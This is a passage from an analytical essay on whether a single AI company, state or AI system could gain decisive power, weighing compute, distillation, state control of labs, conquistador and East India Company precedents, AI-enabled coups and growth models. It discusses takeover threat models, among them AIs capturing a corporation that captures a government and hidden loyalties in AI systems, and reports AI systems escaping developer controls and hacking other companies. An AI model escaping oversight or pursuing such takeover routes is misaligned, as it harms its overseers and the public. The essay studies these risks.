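The followers have managed this with far fewer chips. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The essay considers three ways a company with a tenth of the compute might make up for the shortfall.

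A project could make better discoveries of its own. But testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, and the companies with the most compute made many of the most important discoveries, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Rivals could copy the leaders' methods. Seven months after DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had come close to reproducing it from limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. If secrets last only seven months, a company that makes 30% of all discoveries is two months ahead. In both cases, however, everyone could see that the result was possible, and a project that told nobody about its results would not give rivals that hint.

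According to the essay, smaller companies benefit most from a third method, *distillation*, in which they collect many answers from a leading model and train their own model on them. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens. Roughly 4 billion tokens can be enough to pass on much of a model's reasoning ability. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in compute several times smaller but does not remove it.

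Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, weakens Wei Dai's reply. A model's answers are good training data for a competitor's model, whereas competitors can't learn how to build a search engine from Google's search results. A company that sells answers therefore gives away some of its lead, though less than if it published the model's weights.

#### When followers publish

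Followers also learn from one another. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese AI companies publish their models' code and weights and charge far less than foreign competitors. Other developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, and wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. Luong argues that this openness lets Chinese companies innovate close to the frontier despite a shortage of compute.

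But the leaders can read these publications too. In Kokotajlo's analogy, Chinese openness is part of the wind that pushes both cars. It shortens the leader's lead in clock time without taking any ideas away from the leader.

Companies may not keep publishing as much as they do now. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of publishing less, and that Meta has gone back and forth on openness after arguing for open models in 2024. The success of DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 pushed Baidu toward more openness. If most companies stopped publishing, a leader could keep its lead in calendar time for longer.

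### Selling one model and using a better one

A company can also sell a good model and keep its best one for itself, as leading companies sometimes do for reasons of safety, profit or competition. Epoch AI can't score a model without enough public test results, so the measured lags leave out any lead that companies have in private. Epoch's list for May 2026, for example, includes an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematical research that has no score.

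Suppose a company uses each model internally for six months before it sells access. Followers can't distil the model until they have access to it, so if they match it four months after its release, they reach the company's level ten months after the company did. Meanwhile, the company can use the model for its own research, and Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same. In April 2026 Epoch judged the benefit "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years.

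This strategy avoids most of Christiano's objection, since the company still has revenue, but competition limits how long it can wait. Cloutier and colleagues report that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid sales growth. If a company waited a year to release each model while its rivals released theirs immediately, customers could download something better for free. With followers four to eight months behind, a company that depends on sales can probably hold back its best model for a few months at most, unless its private lead is much larger than its public one. A government project has no customers to lose, so it could wait for as long as it kept its discoveries secret.

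## Companies and the states that govern them

A government that wants a secret AI project can build on the companies it already governs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic operate under American law, and DeepSeek and Alibaba under Chinese law. Christiano's fourth premise is that no company can command a large enough share of the world's spending. Even a company that did could win only if its own government let it keep the money and continue working.

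A company might also gain control of its government. The US federal government spends about 6% of world output each year, about thirty times as much as Amazon spends on everything it builds. If a company with Amazon's budget for building could direct this spending, it would gain the equivalent of about five doublings at once without increasing its sales.

### What a government can do to a company

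Besides taxing AI companies, the US government can make them accept contracts for national defence and put those contracts ahead of their other work. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president this power, along with powers to ration scarce materials and pay for new production. The act also lets competitors make joint plans with the government's approval without breaking competition law. A president who wanted several AI companies to pool their chips could try such a plan before trying to buy the companies.

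The government has also used the act to collect information. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under it that required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

None of these powers gives the government ownership of a company. The original act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953 and has to renew the rest every few years. A company may also refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, so it is unclear whether the government could demand a version of a model that the company had never offered.

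US presidents have little authority to seize companies on their own. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress. Congress could nationalise an AI company, but the Constitution would require the government to pay a fair price. For Anthropic alone, that would be about $1.8 trillion, roughly a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year.

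A minority stake costs less. In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10% of the chip maker Intel, mostly in return for subsidies it had already promised, and took no seat on the board. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, later suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their shares to US sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Five per cent of Anthropic would be worth about $90 billion. The public would get some of the profits, but a passive shareholder of that size can't decide what a company trains or who may use it.

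The US government can classify research that it pays for or controls, but it has no general power to classify what a private company discovers with its own money. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design no matter who worked it out. Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI. Export rules can already stop a company from selling chips or model weights abroad, and from sharing controlled technology with foreign employees inside the United States.

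The president can therefore obstruct or redirect an AI company fairly easily. To merge several companies into one project, he would need their consent or an act of Congress.

### Whether a takeover is inevitable

In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compared the likely arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps with a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI developers, and didn't think it had to involve literal nationalisation. He expected the developers to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

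His main reason is that superintelligence would be a weapon, and democracies don't leave their most powerful weapons to chief executives. He notes that private firms make parts for American nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one. He also doubts that any company could keep out Chinese spies alone, or that competing companies would slow down when their safety tests gave ambiguous results.

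Governments sometimes move very fast. Aschenbrenner recalls that in early 2020 most American officials seemed unconcerned about Covid, and that a few weeks later Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. A tenth of US output would now be about three times the world's yearly capital spending on AI. However, the government could send out relief cheques within weeks, while chip factories take years to build. If Washington becomes alarmed late, it will have to work mostly with chips that companies already own, which makes some arrangement with those companies more likely.

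The government may also become alarmed too late. If the first system to alarm it were also the first that could do AI research by itself, other developers would by then have much of the same knowledge and enough chips to build their own, and seizing the leading developer might gain the government only a year. It would have more time if AI took over many ordinary jobs before it could improve itself, because officials could then bring the largest data centres under control before the decisive systems arrived. Nobody knows whether there will be such an interval. Many people who work on AI expect the two abilities to arrive close together, since a system that can work on long tasks unaided should also be useful for research.

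Steel, electricity and computing all had enormous military value, but no government took over their development as the United States took over that of the atomic bomb. The internet began with Defense Department money, but universities did most of the work and businesses later built on it freely. The bomb was different because it required separating isotopes, which only a few enormous plants could do. AI resembles the bomb if only the largest data centres can produce a decisive system, and electricity if many smaller ones can.

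A forecast like Aschenbrenner's can also help bring about what it predicts. *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of national security partly because influential people persuade others to see it as one. The paper argues that he is promoting a race between states while describing it as inevitable, and that he gives too little thought to a pause. This criticism doesn't settle whether he is right about what officials will do. If anything, it makes his forecast more plausible, because many people in Washington and Silicon Valley have read his essays.

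Government control of AI also faces organised resistance. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer observes that every major revolution in information technology has eventually brought calls for central management or state ownership. He wants the United States to reject such calls again.

People who favour a takeover don't agree on what should trigger it. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. According to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders think the government should consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they prove financially unviable in the market. The state would then get the companies cheaply because their AI had made too little money, nearly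 the opposite of the crisis Aschenbrenner had in mind.

### What the US government has done so far

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. It also wanted the Defense Department to give AI the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) treats the recommendation as part of a growing demand for government involvement, and argues that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Congress has not set up such a programme. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the White House compared to the Manhattan Project, but it gives scientists at government laboratories better AI tools and does not change the companies.

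The most serious confrontation was over military use. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, one on the mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or to declare the company a risk to the military supply chain. When Anthropic still refused, he declared it a supply-chain risk. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic sued, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department.

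The government evidently could punish a laboratory, and it found a competitor willing to take the work. But it did not make Anthropic comply, and the punishment did not stop the company from overtaking OpenAI in sales.

By September, AI systems had escaped their developers' controls and broken into other companies' computers, and both parties in Congress were worried. On 29 September, the leading developers signed an accord at the White House promising to police themselves. They agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems worked as intended, and to try to stop the systems from hacking, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

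Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. (Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The appointment fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that the national security state would get involved. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports that Clayton gave a reason similar to Aschenbrenner's, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

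The force has much less power than its name suggests. It has 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government's role should be. Under its charter, it is also to propose ways to improve the federal response to hacks and other incidents using existing legal authority, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that the force won't do its own AI research. The administration hasn't presented it as a regulator either. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let the companies set up their own organisation to write safety and security standards.

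In November the Justice Department launched a task force to protect American AI from foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force would help companies keep their secrets, but it gives the government no say in what they build.

On 30 November some of the companies asked to be regulated more strictly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory audits and a delay of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one, and suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, Washington had passed no new laws in the eleven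 weeks since Amodei's first appeal. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the proposal as an attempt to burden smaller competitors with costs that only large companies can afford.

That could change soon. Democrats take over Congress in 2027 and want action on AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Trump could still veto what they pass, and he has resisted tighter regulation because he says it would help China.

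### China's hold over its companies

The Chinese government faces fewer legal obstacles. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services, and since August 2023 companies have had to register chatbots and similar systems and pass a security assessment before they offer them to the public. The state can also act through ownership. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board. A 1% stake would normally give a shareholder almost no influence, so the size of a stake is a poor guide to Chinese state control.

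Owners of large Chinese companies know that the government can punish them if they resist. In November 2020, after a critical speech by the founder of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, regulators stopped the company's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest listing in history at the time. An American regulator could not easily do the same to Anthropic after a similar speech by its founder. The Chinese government also monitors individual AI researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the government had advised leading researchers not to travel to the United States.

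But Beijing has not merged China's AI laboratories. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu AI and others compete for customers and staff, and most of them publish their models' weights. A government running them as one secret project would be unlikely to allow this. Beijing may see more benefit in spreading Chinese models around the world, or it may share the American investors' doubt that AI will soon determine who dominates.

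Neither the American nor the Chinese government has state control in the sense that matters for Christiano's argument. A national total counts as one project only if somebody can decide what all the large data centres work on, and by December 2026 nobody in Washington or Beijing was doing that. China's leaders could probably take that control by issuing instructions. An American president would need new legislation, a wartime emergency or companies that wanted to cooperate, and the companies' own appeals suggest that willing ones may not be hard to find.

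### Taking over a state from within

All of this assumes that the government stays independent of the companies it governs. Kokotajlo questioned that assumption in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he returned to his dispute with Christiano. He explained that he had imagined a corporation taking over the US government through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery", never one fighting a war against the United States. He added that AIs the corporation had built or bought would usually have taken over the corporation first.

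If Kokotajlo is right, the company's budget matters little, because an AI that controls a company that controls a government can draw on the state's resources without having earned or conquered them. He thinks small groups often gain control of much larger ones this way, and his best evidence comes from the European conquests of the sixteenth century.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as largely a diplomatic process. The conqueror persuades people to obey, defeats one rival at a time, and uses the allies from each victory in the next fight. It therefore doesn't have to be stronger than everybody else combined. It can start with few resources and grow, as long as its opponents don't unite against it early.

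The table gives approximate numbers for three such conquests. (The figures for the opposing armies are the least certain, since most of them come from the winners.)

| Conquest | The newcomers | Their opponents | Local help | Later control by the home state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 soldiers at the landing | An empire of several million people | Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs | Royal judges governed from 1528 and a viceroy from 1535 |
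| Peru, 1532–1533 | 168 men at Cajamarca | An Inca army of 40,000 to 80,000 nearby | One side in a civil war, and subject peoples | The Crown defeated a revolt by conquistadors in 1548 |
| Bengal, 1757 | About 3,000 troops, two thirds of them Indian | About 50,000 troops | A rival general and leading bankers | Parliament regulated the company from 1773, and the Crown replaced it in 1858 |

#### Cortés in Mexico

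Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 and captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, by August 1521. His men had steel and horses, but Kokotajlo doubts that their equipment gave them an overwhelming advantage. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, and many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth because it was more comfortable and protected them nearly as well. They were nearly wiped out several times, and they lost hundreds of men in one night when they fled the capital in the summer of 1520.

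The Spaniards recovered because they had allies. Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had long fought and never subdued, sheltered them and supplied thousands of soldiers. Kokotajlo puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98%. At that share, the roughly 900 Spaniards at the final siege would have been part of an army of about 45,000, and many historians think it was larger.

This undermines the usual story that a few hundred men defeated an empire. The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that disease and divisions among the native peoples were the Spaniards' greatest advantages. The Spaniards' own accounts of their achievements are also unreliable. According to Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, these accounts recast an exploitative campaign as a just war.

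But the allies strengthen the example for Kokotajlo's purposes. A very large coalition won the war, and the Spaniards, who made up about 2% of it, came to rule the country. The Tlaxcalans had presumably meant to use the Spaniards against an old enemy. They received privileges for their help but became subjects of the Spanish king.

#### Pizarro in Peru

Francisco Pizarro met the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca in November 1532. Atahualpa left his army outside the town and entered the square with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. Pizarro's 168 men killed many of the attendants and captured Atahualpa. According to John Hemming's *The Conquest of the Incas* (1970), the army could have overwhelmed the Spaniards, but its commanders would not attack while their ruler was a hostage.

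Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother Huáscar, and many of Huáscar's supporters at first welcomed the Spaniards. Pizarro executed Atahualpa in 1533 and occupied the capital, Cuzco, that November. The Spaniards had replaced the top leadership very quickly, but in 1536 the Incas besieged Cuzco for months, and the Spaniards did not capture the last independent Inca stronghold until 1572. An invader who controls a ruler may be able to issue the state's commands without having the loyalty of the people who have to carry them out.

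#### Disease and other people's navies

Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the Aztec emperor Cuitláhuac within months of his accession. It may also have reached the Andes before Pizarro and killed Atahualpa's father, whose death led to the Inca civil war. Kokotajlo argued that even if epidemics had reduced the defenders' strength by 90%, invaders who beat an opponent 10,000 times their size would still have beaten one 1,000 times their size. But losing that many people can weaken a society far more than proportionately, because the survivors may no longer have working governments or armies. An AI probably could not count on a natural epidemic to weaken its opponents.

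His other answer is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who had no epidemic to help him. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers and by 1513 had seized several of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, according to Kokotajlo's essay *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Afonso failed to take Aden, one of the most important ports, and mostly controlled harbours and sea routes, while the great inland states remained independent. He was also the Portuguese king's governor and commanded royal ships.

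Cortés and Pizarro depended on a state too, although less directly. Pizarro had a royal licence for his conquest. Cortés had defied the governor of Cuba, but he defeated the larger force the governor sent to arrest him and persuaded most of its men to join him. He then needed the king's approval to keep what he had taken, and eventually lost the government of Mexico to royal officials. The small groups Kokotajlo describes took over much larger societies, but in each case a large state soon controlled what they had conquered.

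#### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company is the closest precedent for a modern corporation, since it had shareholders, directors and a business to run. By the 1750s it had traded in India for a century and a half, but it still had only 35 permanent employees at its London head office, according to William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019).

The East India Company's directors wanted profitable trade and were wary of expensive wars. But in June 1757 Robert Clive, who commanded its troops in Bengal, conspired with Mir Jafar, one of the ruling nawab's generals, and with bankers who wanted the nawab gone. At the battle of Plassey, Mir Jafar kept a large part of the army out of the fighting, and Clive won with about 3,000 men. The company made Mir Jafar the new nawab and received about £2.5 million. In 1765, after another war, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect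 Bengal's taxes. By then it effectively ruled more than 20 million people.

Those taxes paid for an army of about 200,000 by 1803, twice as large as Britain's own. The company did not need a state's income to gain control of Bengal, which then provided one. A company with a smaller budget than a state's can therefore still become as powerful as a state if it captures one and collects its taxes.

But the East India Company had also relied on the British state throughout. Parliament protected its monopoly on trade with Asia. Royal Navy ships helped it retake Calcutta a few months before Plassey, and a regiment of the British army fought in the battle. When the company nearly went bankrupt in 1772, it needed a government loan, and Parliament used the opportunity to start regulating it. Many members of Parliament owned its shares, which slowed regulation but didn't stop it. The Crown took over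 its government in India after the rebellion of 1857.

Britain gradually gained control of the East India Company after Bengal's rulers had lost control of it in their own territory. Britain had plenty of time to do so, and began serious regulation 16 years after Plassey. If events moved 10 to 100 times faster, those 16 years would shrink to between two months and a year and a half, and legislatures might not work any faster than they do now. Eleven weeks after Amodei first appealed for regulation, no law had been passed.

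### Whether modern states are as vulnerable

A modern government knows far more about the AI companies in its territory than Atahualpa knew about Spain. It can inspect their offices, tax records and data centres, and it has watched them grow for years. But it also gives them access to its leaders. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advises Trump on AI, according to Khaleej Times, and Engadget reports that the technology companies have donated heavily to the president's White House ballroom while they depend on him for contracts.

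This sort of influence is common and falls far short of control. Anthropic couldn't stop its own government from blacklisting it in February or get the laws it wanted in November. Companies also lobby against one another. In a captured government, officials would keep giving a company what it asked for even when voters, rival companies and the courts all objected.

People have prevented many seizures of state power by refusing to cooperate. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers, police and civil servants to obey, and they may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing their work instead. The threat could come from the leaders of an AI company, a head of state or military officers.

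They identify three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Somebody could give AI systems hidden loyalties, which might survive even after the systems spread through the government and the armed forces. And a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself, gaining unmatched abilities in areas such as strategy, cyberattack and weapons design. The second danger would let a company gain control of a state by selling it software. This would resemble Clive's arrangement with Mir Jafar more than a war, with software the army had bought taking the role of the general who changes sides.

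The proposed safeguards aim to keep any one person from commanding the AI alone. Developers and governments should adopt rules against helping anyone to seize power, and build AI systems that follow those rules no matter who gives the orders. Independent experts should test models for hidden loyalties, and strong security should keep insiders from tampering with them. Developers should also tell several parts of government what their best systems can do and give each of them access, so that the president, the legislature and the courts can check one another. None of these safeguards is reliable yet. Auditors have no proven way to find a well-hidden loyalty in a large model, and a government in a hurry may regard shared access as a security risk.

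Aschenbrenner has the same worry, but for him it is one reason to want a government project. He thinks it quite plausible that the chief executive of a private AI company could stage a coup without the employees' cooperation, since AI would have replaced most of them by then. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would point out that a government project would give its own leaders the same opportunity.

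On the evidence so far, Christiano's premise about companies is sound for an open contest, because the United States can far outspend any company and can tax, restrict or buy those inside its borders. Budgets are a much weaker guide to who would control the winning side. If an AI company's founder, a president or an AI system quietly took control of an American national project, its spending would still be recorded as the government's.

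## When one state is too small

A government that took command of its country's whole AI industry would still have only that country's resources. Christiano's fifth premise is that these are often too small, so the winner would have to be a coalition. Judging by the spending figures alone, whether one country's resources are enough depends on how expensive the decisive inputs become.

Those figures treat each country's share of world output as fixed. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, Davidson considered whether AI could change those shares until one country produced nearly everything. That country would then have a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule.

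### How the larger economy pulls away

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson expects AGI to end this pattern if it can do physical as well as mental work. A country could then turn its output into more workers, in the form of chips and robots, and those workers would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. (He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.)

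He illustrates the idea with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time, and *k* measures how strongly size raises growth. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so a country that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Output becomes infinite when *t* reaches 1 / (*kY*₀). No real economy could do that, and the equation is only meant to describe the approach.

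Suppose two blocs don't trade with each other, and one produces 55 units and the other 45. When 90% of the larger bloc's time to infinity has passed, it produces 55 / (1 − 0.9) = 550 units. The smaller bloc produces 45 / (1 − 0.9 × 45/55), or about 171 units.

| Part of the larger bloc's time to infinity that has passed | Output of the larger bloc | Output of the smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
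|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| 50% | 110 | 76 | 59% |
| 90% | 550 | 171 | 76% |
| 99% | 5,500 | 237 | 96% |
| 99.9% | 55,000 | 246 | 99.6% |

The larger bloc's share rises slowly at first, then quickly. If the bloc starts with growth of 3% a year, it takes 30 years to go from 55% to 76%, but only three more to reach 96%. By then its output would be doubling about every three months. Ord's objection to equations of this type applies here too, because real economies have delays that don't shrink to zero.

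The larger bloc can still come to dominate if growth levels off first. The smaller bloc follows the same path a little over seven years behind, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars. If output ends up doubling every two years, that lag makes the larger bloc 13 times the size of the smaller one. If output never doubles faster than every ten years, the larger bloc's share rises only to about 63%. In Davidson's own example, one country starts 50% larger than another, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth rates. If output ends up doubling every two years, that lead amounts to seven doublings, or a factor of 128. He thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology.

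### Why trade puts the threshold at one half

A group of countries that trade freely grows more like one large economy than like several small ones, so being slightly larger than the next country may not be enough for the largest country to win. The United States, with a quarter of world output, would face a trading bloc with the other three quarters.

If the United States refused to trade with that bloc, its share of output would fall from 25% to under 5% by the time 90% of the others' time to infinity had passed. The others would then produce 750 units and the United States about 36. If it traded with everyone, it would grow along with them and keep its 25% share. Davidson doubts that it could bargain for more, since a country that would lose by refusing to trade can't use refusal as a threat. He adds that a century of trade has not given the United States a majority of world output.

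By contrast, a country with more than half of world output could outgrow everyone else without trading, and can use that threat to get better terms. No country has half of world output today, so in this model Christiano's fifth premise holds for every existing state, at least if they all get the new technology at the same time.

Countries probably won't all start growing faster at once, and the leader in AI could pass half of world output before the others start. Davidson cites Britain as a precedent, saying its share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. American output is now a third of everyone else's combined. If that ratio rose eightfold, to 8:3, the United States would produce over 70% of the total. China starts at about 1:4, and the same increase would give it two thirds.

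The precedent is weaker than this suggests. A footnote in Forethought's account compares the American and Chinese ratios, but the eightfold British rise, from 1% to 8% of world output, spans 1500 to 1900. By the usual estimates, Britain's share was already about 3% in 1700 and reached about 9% in 1870. A threefold rise would put the United States at roughly half and leave China below half. Britain also never came near the threshold, so its history can't show what happens to a country that crosses it.

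A bloc of states can produce more than half of world output. Davidson puts the United States at about 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. These shares add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia left. With South Korea, Taiwan and the slightly higher American share used earlier, the total is about 55%.

These shares use market exchange rates, which are the right measure of the ability to buy chips abroad. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in local prices, the same countries produce only about two fifths of the world's output. Purchasing power may better measure the ability to build factories and robots at home, and by that measure even this coalition is too small.

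### Nobody makes advanced chips alone

The equation also treats output as a single good, but growth depends on many different goods. Advanced chips are the clearest example. The table lists the main dependencies as of late 2025. These change slowly because new plants take years to build.

| What AI chips require | Main source | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Designs and design software | United States (Nvidia, Google, Synopsys, Cadence) | Huawei and others design AI chips in China |
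| Machines that print the finest circuits | Netherlands (ASML, the only supplier), with mirrors from Germany | China is trying to build its own |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC, roughly nine tenths) | TSMC also has a plant in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel compete with it |
| High-speed memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | Micron, an American company, is the third large supplier |
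| Silicon wafers and light-sensitive coatings | Japan | Smaller suppliers in several countries |
| Refined gallium and rare earths | China | The United States and its allies are paying for new mines and refineries |

Neither the United States nor China could make such chips alone without a large loss of output. The United States and its allies together have nearly everything on the list except the minerals. This supports the fifth premise for a reason unrelated to budgets.

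A country can buy from a willing supplier without an alliance, but it needs one if it wants the supplier to refuse to sell to the country's rivals. The Dutch government, for example, keeps ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China.

Breaking off trade would be expensive for many industries besides chips. *U.S.-China Economic Competition* (Almasalkhi, Frank and colleagues, 2025) describes the world's two largest economies as deeply intertwined and warns that changing the relationship could be costly. In 2025 China restricted exports of several rare earths, and within about two months some carmakers in other countries had to stop production lines because they ran out of magnets.

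Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss. Suppose the United States had passed half of world output and then stopped trading, and every country's output fell to a third of its previous level. The American share would be unchanged, so the country would still be on course to outgrow the rest. The loss would also be brief if growth were fast enough. An economy that doubles every year would recover in 19 months, and one that doubles every week would recover in 11 days.

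He thinks a gradual separation is more likely than a sudden one, because American output would keep rising during a gradual separation, only more slowly. The United States might also threaten a break to negotiate an agreement that spares everyone the loss but lets the United States pull ahead.

His example assumes that both sides lose equally. If a country with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its production while the others lost only one third of theirs, its share would fall to about 43%, and it would fall behind the others combined. The side that takes longer to replace the missing goods would lose more. A country that leads in AI may find substitutes quickly, but it would be replacing machines that other companies took decades to develop.

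The leader would also lose little by breaking with other countries only once growth is already very fast. Until then, it has to keep trading with the countries it means to leave behind.

### How quickly followers copy

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that this trade spreads the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technologies others had already developed. A country that wants to outgrow the rest of the world has to make its own discoveries while everyone else copies them.

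The United States could try to stop the copying, but its companies would have reason to resist. When an American company sells an advanced robot to a German one, both companies gain. Other German companies then learn from the robot by taking it apart, but the American seller bears none of the resulting loss to the United States. The government would have to ban such sales or make foreign buyers pay extra for what their whole country learns. Either policy would make Americans poorer in the short run than free trade would.

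Davidson expects the temptation to sell AI labour abroad to be very strong. A country with advanced AI would have almost unlimited mental labour, which is worth most in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. American AI systems might therefore direct German workers in German factories as they build the first advanced robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany too. If several American AI companies competed for this business, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit. Chinese AI companies might take the customers if Washington banned these sales.

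#### Whether copying speeds up too

Kokotajlo disagreed in the discussion under the Forethought essay. He had argued in 2019 that leaks and spying would speed up only a little, and he now said the same of reverse engineering. If a country is progressing at 100 times the normal pace, a rival that takes the usual months or years to copy one of its products will end up with something obsolete. He also expected leaks to become rarer, because AI systems would hold the important secrets and no human spy could join their team.

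Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing does, since a copier works on the same kind of problem with more clues. He and Kokotajlo were imagining different followers. Kokotajlo had in mind people without advanced AI, while Davidson assumed that Europeans would be using American or Chinese systems.

Davidson and Kokotajlo came closer to agreeing about what would happen if the follower's AI were six months behind during a very fast software intelligence explosion. Davidson estimated that the leader's advantage might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also thought four times as fast and were much smarter. He agreed that Germany might then be unable to use Chinese AI to copy American products in time. But he expected followers to get equally good AI once the software explosion ended, and thought they could still catch up if the build-up of robots and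 factories took many more years. Kokotajlo thought the two phases would overlap, so the leader would have more than half of the useful economy by then.

Kokotajlo thinks even a small state might be large enough. He suggested that Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead if nobody attacked or blockaded it. But he withdrew the example when he tried to add numbers, because if Israel had 5% of the world's compute and the United States had more than ten times as much, the Americans would catch up too quickly. He then simply assumed that the Americans would need six more months, which he called unlikely. His difficulty supports Christiano, since a small state's software lead doesn't last long against a rival with far more chips.

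Davidson also questioned why the winner should be a single country. He argued that if one company doesn't outgrow the world by itself, it must be sharing the gains with others, and ASML and TSMC have more to offer it than most American companies do. The group that pulls ahead would then be a network of companies in several countries. It would be confined to the United States only if the American government restricted trade. Kokotajlo answered that Europeans once built factories, mines and railways all over Africa, America and India, and that having them there did not protect those places from being dominated. Davidson found the comparison chilling, but pointed out that governments could tax what is produced on their soil.

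Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. The United States doesn't act as one coordinated body, and many Americans would object to cutting off other democracies and making everyone poorer for the sake of dominance. A small group that had seized power might do it anyway. Davidson thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries, or that a bloc led by China would do something similar. The members of such a bloc would also have to trust one another not to try to outgrow the other members in the same way.

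### What economic size can't buy

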